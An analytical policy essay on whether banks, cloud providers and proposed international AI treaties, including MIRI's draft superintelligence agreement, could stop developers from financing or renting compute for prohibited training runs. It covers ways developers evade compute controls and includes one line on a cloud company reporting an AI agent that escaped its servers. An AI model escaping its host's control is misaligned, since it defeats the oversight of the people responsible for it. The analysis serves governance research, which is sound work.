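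The effect on costs has been larger and has lasted longer. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) describes another BOFIT study, which found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere. A fixed Russian budget therefore buys only a little more than half as much. Some of the increase may come from Russians buying better versions of the same goods. Most of the period came before the order, so the figure reflects Western sanctions in general.

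Payment problems also persist. In June 2026 a senior Sberbank executive complained that payments needed more and more intermediary banks, which often rejected them without explanation (South China Morning Post, 2026).

These results suggest that threatening banks would do more to raise the price an AI developer pays for foreign chips and computing than to stop it from buying them. A developer makes a few large payments, which its government probably considers a priority, so a single willing bank without dollar business might be enough to handle them. But large payments are easier for intelligence agencies to notice, and a seller that wants to keep its American customers may refuse the money whichever bank sends it.

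### Chinese developers and rented chips

When banks refuse lawful business, a developer gets less than the law allows. Chip rental, by contrast, for years gave Chinese developers lawful access abroad to chips that American rules stopped them from buying. INF Tech was using about 2,300 rented chips in Indonesia for financial and scientific systems. Tencent's $1.2 billion arrangement in Japan was more than six times as large. Both arrangements predate the November 2026 licence rule.

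Larger developers did the same. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. At least eleven entities with links to the Chinese state have also sought, though not necessarily obtained, restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Many Chinese customers have reserved computing for five to seven years, so the new rule affects contracts signed when nobody thought they needed a licence.

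Tan doubts that individual rentals matter much, because 2,300 chips are enough to adjust a leading model but far too few to train a new one. This is right for the largest models but not for all useful ones. If INF Tech's chips are B200s, each can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might achieve a third of that. Over three months the whole cluster would perform:

2,300 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

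That is about four times what DeepSeek's V3 needed, and slightly above the threshold at which the United States bans investment in a Chinese AI system. Tencent's 15,000 chips could perform nearly 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time. The leading American developers probably use several times that for their largest models.

It is uncertain how much computing Chinese firms rent abroad, because cloud companies rarely publish their customers' names. In January 2025, the press reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on computing outside China, more than it planned to spend on chips at home. ByteDance disputed the report. If the figures were roughly right, offshore computing was a main source of supply for at least one of China's largest developers.

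Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical means. A developer could try to hide by splitting its training among several data centres, renting through shell companies or disguising its location. The American bureau that enforces the chip rules already struggles to check where physical chips go. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on data centres questioning customers who may be their largest source of income.

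### A few banks and a few suppliers

Threats and voluntary refusals have more effect where a few firms control access to something that everyone needs. In *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, Matvos and Neiman measured this concentration among banks, using data on which banks hold accounts with which others. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the ten most central banks account for 77 per cent of total centrality in the dollar network and 52 per cent in the yuan network. Centrality measures how likely a random path through the network is to reach a given bank. In developing and emerging economies, 90 per cent of the banks that list any correspondents have one for dollars, but only 34 per cent have one for yuan.

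Sanctions cut the share of targeted banks with a dollar correspondent from 87 to 28 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar that no government had targeted also lost connections to Western currencies, although they might have been expected to take over the targeted banks' business. Many turned to the yuan. In 2021 the yuan almost never offered Belarusian banks the shortest payment route to a foreign bank, but by 2025 it did for about a fifth of those banks. Outside the heavily sanctioned countries the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point, so the dollar's general position has hardly changed.

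Cloud computing is concentrated too. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60 per cent of the world cloud infrastructure market in late 2025. All three are American, so an American asset freeze would bind them everywhere. But this figure covers all kinds of cloud service, and INF Tech and Tencent got their chips through smaller Asian providers. Nvidia matters more as a point of control than those providers, because nearly all of them buy from it.

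Chinese chips weaken that control. Beijing has required technology companies to use more domestic chips. Tan reports that when Washington allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing responded coolly and was considering import limits. A developer that trains on Huawei chips in China does not need a foreign cloud company. Chinese suppliers still have too few advanced chips to export many, so data centres in Southeast Asia cannot easily replace Nvidia yet, though strict American rules give them a reason to try.

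State-owned banks weaken financial sanctions, but less than their ownership suggests. Bank of China said in January 2025 that it would provide at least one trillion yuan, about $137 billion, to China's AI industry over five years. It was also one of the three state banks that refused payments from sanctioned Russian firms in 2024. Like most large Chinese banks, it does enough business in dollars to fear American penalties, even when its government wants the trade to continue.

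Bank of Kunlun, which belongs to China's state oil company, had much less to lose. The United States cut it off from American banks in 2012 for serving Iranian banks, but it remained the main channel for payments between China and Iran for years. It cut back in late 2018, when the United States restored its Iran sanctions, so even a bank that had already lost its dollar accounts did not ignore Washington completely. A sanctioned Chinese developer would find it easier to borrow at home, since a domestic loan in yuan needs no foreign bank. An American threat to cut off Bank of China for making such a loan would also put a large part of the two countries' trade at risk.

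## What would an international AI agreement have to say to bind lenders and cloud companies?

If the United States and China both joined an agreement on AI, neither would need to threaten the other's banks, because each government could forbid lenders and cloud companies at home from financing dangerous AI development or renting out chips for it. The agreement's wording would determine whether governments had to do so. The one binding treaty on AI mentions neither loans nor rented chips. A much stricter draft treaty mentions both, but in a clause addressed to governments rather than companies.

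### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members.

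Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that suits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's obligations to them or take other appropriate measures (European Commission, 2025), and it must declare which it has chosen.

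The Commission proposed that the EU apply the obligations themselves, through its AI Act and related laws, to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, put them into service or use them there. A Frankfurt bank that lends to a developer in S does none of these things, and neither does a German cloud company that rents chips to a developer with no customers in Europe.

Exemptions remove most of the convention's remaining coverage. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that this exemption covers private companies as well as government bodies. The convention also excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet available for use. Training runs usually fall under the research exemption, so the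 convention would not normally cover renting chips for training, even if T and U had both joined.

T could still go further than the convention requires, for example by making its cloud companies check whether a customer's system threatens human rights. The companies would then owe that duty because T chose to impose it, not because the convention required it.

### A draft to prevent superintelligence

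The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. It expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty with commentary. They concede that the political will for it does not exist today.

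The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models beyond 10²³. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these limits. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the level at which the United States forbids investment in a Chinese AI system, and about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before starting. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared data centre that inspectors could visit.

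The draft clearly requires parties to prohibit certain work by private developers. Under Article IV, each party agrees not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct a run above the limit. Article VIII extends this duty to prohibited research, such as work that would make powerful models much cheaper to train. Under Article IX, parties must penalise researchers and organisations that do such research, and pass new statutes if needed.

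Article VIII.4 covers the kinds of support that lenders and cloud companies provide. It bars parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research, and its examples include "funding" and "hosting". But the parties are states. Read alone, the article restricts only what states themselves do, so T would comply if it kept its own money and servers out of a project, even if a private bank in T lent to the project.

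Scher and colleagues intended more than that. Their commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires a worker in a second to remotely operate chips in a third. They wanted each state to be responsible for preventing the part that happens in its own jurisdiction. The articles don't quite achieve this for lenders, because Article VIII.3 requires states to stop entities from carrying out prohibited research, and a bank that pays for research does not carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring states to forbid private persons from doing anything it forbids states to do, including assisting with prohibited activities. The draft has no equivalent provision.

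Article I gives some support to the broader reading. It bars a party from permitting activities that materially advance towards superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", and one could argue that Article VIII.4 describes funding as such an activity. That argument might persuade other governments that T was in breach, but it would give T's parliament little guidance on what to put in a criminal statute.

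Article VIII.4 also covers only research. An oversized training run that uses familiar methods is not clearly research, so a loan to pay for one may fall outside the clause. The draft instead stops the run at the data centre. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in under 12 days. Even 750 chips, which the American remote-access rule lets a Chinese developer rent without a licence, would reach that total in about 16 days. If U had joined the agreement, it would therefore have to stop the cloud company from hosting the run, and on-site inspectors would be able to detect it. The bank's loan might stay lawful, but the developer could no longer spend it on chips in U.

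A developer in a state that had not joined could still rent chips in a member state for smaller runs. The draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties but allows remote access if the agreement's technical body monitors the chips. It leaves bans on such rentals and on non-parties' access to AI models as steps that members could add later.

Sanctions are optional too. If one party accuses another of a breach, an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China can "call for sanctions". The council acts only by consensus, so either country could block sanctions on its own developers, much as it can with its veto in the Security Council. Article XII lists economic sanctions and asset restrictions among the measures states should normally try before they sabotage or bomb a data centre. Neither provision would oblige T to freeze a developer's account.

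### Other drafts and the US–China talks

Most other proposals cover chips in more detail than money. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states promise not to develop systems beyond a "Moratorium Threshold" and to impose regulations under a separate "Danger Threshold". Only the promise to regulate clearly requires domestic rules for companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the verification and enforcement policies in eight proposals.

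*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield that includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such an agreement would probably leave out lenders, as the nuclear treaty does. The paper also objects that the international proposals depend on tools that are not ready for governments to use, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed. A ban on lending doesn't need these tools, since banks already record whom they pay.

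The United States and China are discussing a much more modest arrangement, which would not require either government to stop a loan or a cloud rental. After their September 2026 summit, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

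The incident channel could still lead to duties for companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). A cloud company might also have to report if a customer's AI agent escaped from the company's servers.

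TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent has also spoken of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". If the two governments defined that phrase as resolution 1540 does, the protocol would cover criminal groups but not developers working under a government's authority. The same article quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thought that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Rented chips would probably be left to those meetings too.

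### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that compute providers should check their largest customers as banks do. A provider would identify customers who exceeded a government-set threshold of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases, and the government could tell it to refuse service. A year later, Heim and several colleagues described four roles for providers: securing models and data, keeping records, verifying what customers claim, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. They thought a provider could often tell from billing data, chip usage and network traffic that a customer was training a large model, without reading the customer's data.

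These proposals work through domestic law. An agreement would require every member to pass such a law, so that a developer that failed the checks in T could not move to a laxer member state.

*From Compute to Coercion* connects customer checks to the older duty of due diligence, under which a state must take reasonable care to prevent certain harms. The state would meet this duty by regulating providers, though the paper doesn't claim that providers owe such a duty under international law. The rules would be stricter where the possible harm is more severe or likely, and where the provider knows more and has more control over the infrastructure. The measures range from identifying customers to suspending their access. In the *Alabama* case, the Geneva arbitrators similarly measured Britain's duty by the risk to the other side.

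A state that makes a reasonable effort meets its due diligence obligation even if the effort fails. If the developer got past a careful provider with forged company records, neither T nor U would have done anything wrong. This assigns blame fairly, but it would not satisfy governments that believe one successful training run could be catastrophic, so MIRI's draft also relies on inspectors.

Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international organisation should certify whole jurisdictions and leave the supervision of companies to each government. Its auditors would check whether a country's rules and regulators met agreed standards. Member countries would not import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or send those countries the specialised chips that AI needs. Trager and colleagues based the proposal partly on the Financial Action Task Force.

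Certification would put pressure on T's government through firms that have done nothing wrong. If T let one cloud company serve a banned developer, T's exporters could lose customers abroad and its data centres could lose their chip supplies. Those firms would then have a strong reason to demand better enforcement. Banks would face this pressure only if the standards also covered lending, which the proposal would have to add because it was about civilian AI companies.

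### Who broke the rule?

Suppose the developer in S sets up a shell company, rents 1,000 H100s from the cloud company, claims to be designing drugs, and trains a banned model. MIRI's draft forbids parties from letting anyone "conduct" such a run. The developer chose the code and the data, while the cloud company supplied the machines and perhaps the engineers who kept them running. If only the developer conducted the run, the main duty to punish falls on S, which may not have joined the agreement or may have encouraged the developer. If the cloud company also conducted it, T must act too.

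A cloud provider's responsibility would depend on what it knew and did. A provider that checked its customer and was told a convincing lie is hardly to blame. One that saw the chips run at full power for weeks, in a pattern typical of training, and asked no questions is more to blame. If its own engineers wrote the training code, most people would say it took part. Resellers make responsibility harder to judge, because the owner of the chips may never deal with the person who uses them.

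An agreement could avoid having to choose by giving each party to the deal its own duty. The developer must not train the model, the cloud provider must not run large jobs without approval, and the lender must not pay for them without approval. The cloud provider would then be responsible for any checks it skipped, even if only the developer had lied.

MIRI's draft would make those checks easy, because it requires written approval for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. A cloud company or a bank could ask for a copy, just as the American export bureau tells banks to get a copy of a customer's licence. A provider could reasonably doubt a developer who wanted 1,000 H100s for a month but claimed its training jobs were too small to need approval, because those chips could pass 10²² operations in under three hours. The provider would still need some way to tell training from ordinary use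 of a finished model, which needs no approval under the draft.

### The loan and the rental under three clauses

Suppose an agreement bans the developer's training run wherever it takes place, and S has not joined. The bank in T wants to finance the run, and the cloud company from T wants to host it in U. The table compares three clauses the agreement might contain, assuming that members have passed the laws they promised and that the duty to prohibit covers both a member's companies abroad and everyone on its territory.

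| Who has joined | Duty not to assist | Duty to prohibit | Duty to prohibit, plus secondary sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and U | Both companies may go on | Both must stop | Both must stop |
| T only | Both may go on | Both must stop | Both must stop |
| U only | Both may go on | The cloud company must stop; the bank may lend | The cloud company must stop; the bank may lend, but risks its accounts in member states |
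| Neither | Both may go on | Both may go on | Both may go on, but risk losing accounts, customers or chips |

A duty not to assist would not cover any private firm. It might not cover a state-owned bank either, because ownership alone does not make a bank's loans the acts of its government. It would cover T's government if T guaranteed the loan, and U's government if U ran the data centre itself.

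A duty to prohibit covers the bank and the cloud company as soon as T joins. If the clause covered only conduct on a member's territory, the cloud company could go on working in a non-member U. A wider clause would still not cover either firm's separate subsidiary in a non-member state, unless the parent had to control its subsidiaries. The American investment rules already impose such a duty on parent companies. The clause would also not reach S's own banks, or a member's bank if its government never enforces the law.

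Secondary sanctions reach further, but they cannot bind T or U, because under treaty law an agreement creates no obligations for a state without its consent. A small bank that lends in its own currency and has no business in member states could ignore the threat of these sanctions.

Such banks would be harder to find if China were a member. Beijing would have to prohibit small Chinese banks, like those Russian companies have used, from making banned loans, and foreign banks that did not fear losing their dollar accounts might fear losing their yuan accounts. For payments, China's membership might matter more than any improvement in the sanctions' wording.

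### A clause that covers both companies

A clause meant to reach the bank and the cloud company could read:

> Each party shall prohibit persons in its territory, and its nationals and companies anywhere, from financing a banned training run or providing computing power for one, if they know or have good reason to suspect that they are doing so. This prohibition applies wherever the developer is, and to contracts signed before this agreement.

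It names computing power separately because a ban on financing alone would probably miss most rentals. The phrase "wherever the developer is" prevents T from arguing that the run was lawful in S. The sentence on earlier contracts follows the Security Council's resolution on Rhodesia, and it matters because Chinese developers have reserved foreign computing power for five years or more.

If an agreement banned only loans for a prohibited training run, a bank could still lend the developer money for salaries, which would free other money for the run. The agreement could close that gap by banning all new finance for any developer that carries out a prohibited run. Someone would then have to decide which developers had done so and publish their names. A listed developer should have a chance to answer the evidence, as European courts required in the Kadi case. If both the United States and China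 had to agree to the decision, the list would probably include few American or Chinese developers.

### States that stay out

A developer could move its borrowing and cloud rentals to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expect a US–China agreement without global enforcement to last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

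In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China join, while a few states with much weaker AI industries do not. He suggests letting members withdraw on four months' notice. The fastest builders have needed roughly that long to complete a large data centre, so members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up. But an outsider that could rent a large cluster would not need to build anything. Finke's reasoning therefore also supports controlling rentals to non-parties from the start, whereas MIRI's draft leaves those controls for later.

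Defenders of such agreements answer that outsiders need a supply of chips, which few companies make. A data centre in a non-member U would run on ageing hardware once members stopped selling to it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks members could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. He adds that enough untracked chips in those states could make the scheme unworkable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 in one cluster would reach the draft's limit in about three hours. The chip argument therefore applies much more strongly to a country that has few chips now than to one that has stockpiled them.

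### Costs, privacy and retaliation

Under MIRI's draft, three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit for an unmonitored cluster. A university department that owned them would have to declare them and perhaps move them to a larger site. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, since the department would keep its chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do. That seems right for a university with a good network connection, but the requirement might be onerous for a hospital that keeps patient data on its own machines.

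Customer checks alone would cost less, but banks' experience suggests that some providers would refuse customers from difficult countries. An agreement could reduce these refusals by protecting any provider that had seen a valid approval, even if the approval later turned out to be a mistake. A high threshold for checks would also exempt most customers.

Privacy is a more serious problem. For an approved run, MIRI's draft requires the developer's government to hand over all the training code and give inspectors supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors may not remove storage devices, and the technical body must guard against leaks. But Article X requires that body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. So a Malaysian company would reveal its methods to the two governments whose companies compete with it.

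Governments could also misuse the records to watch researchers or political opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan are open to authoritarian abuse, but reply that a company that built a controllable superintelligence would hold far more dangerous power. That reply is less convincing to someone who thinks this outcome is unlikely, but they could still support customer checks for very large rentals, because the provider already holds most of the information it would need.

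Sanctions under an agreement might also provoke retaliation. Article XII.8 of MIRI's draft forbids reprisals against "Protective Actions", and its examples include cyberattacks and strikes on AI hardware. The article treats sanctions as something states do before they take Protective Actions. Read literally, it therefore forbids a party to retaliate against another party's air strike but not against its asset freeze. This is probably an oversight, and a drafter could correct it in a few words.

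Article I is more useful here, because it requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in non-party states. A member that used a blocking law to make its cloud companies serve a sanctioned developer in S would probably breach this duty. The duty does not cover sanctions on another member's developers. If China were a member, a Chinese developer could still use Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to sue a cloud company that had dropped it, unless the agreement required China to rule out such suits. Non-party states would not be bound by the agreement, and could restrict exports of metals or other goods that members need.

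### Training spread over many sites

A developer might avoid inspection by training one model on many small clusters. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such clusters would take about a week if they worked together without losing speed. That assumption is optimistic because chips in different places exchange data slowly, but methods for training over ordinary networks are improving.

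The draft makes this illegal, because chips that are networked to work together count as one cluster wherever they are. But it would be hard to detect, because each host would see a customer with 16 chips, which is below the level at which anyone has to ask questions. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He admits that competent adversaries might fool the internet providers, and that lower limits would make chip tracking more intrusive.

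Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes two years to train on 16 chips today would take less than three months on the same chips after two years of progress. The draft therefore restricts research. That restriction would be the hardest part to enforce against lenders, since a grant for a few researchers looks like any other grant.

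Lenders are better placed than hosts to notice training spread over many sites. One hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. A bank that financed them all would see one borrower buying chips for a hundred addresses, and could ask why. A developer that paid from its own profits or borrowed from a hundred lenders would avoid that check.
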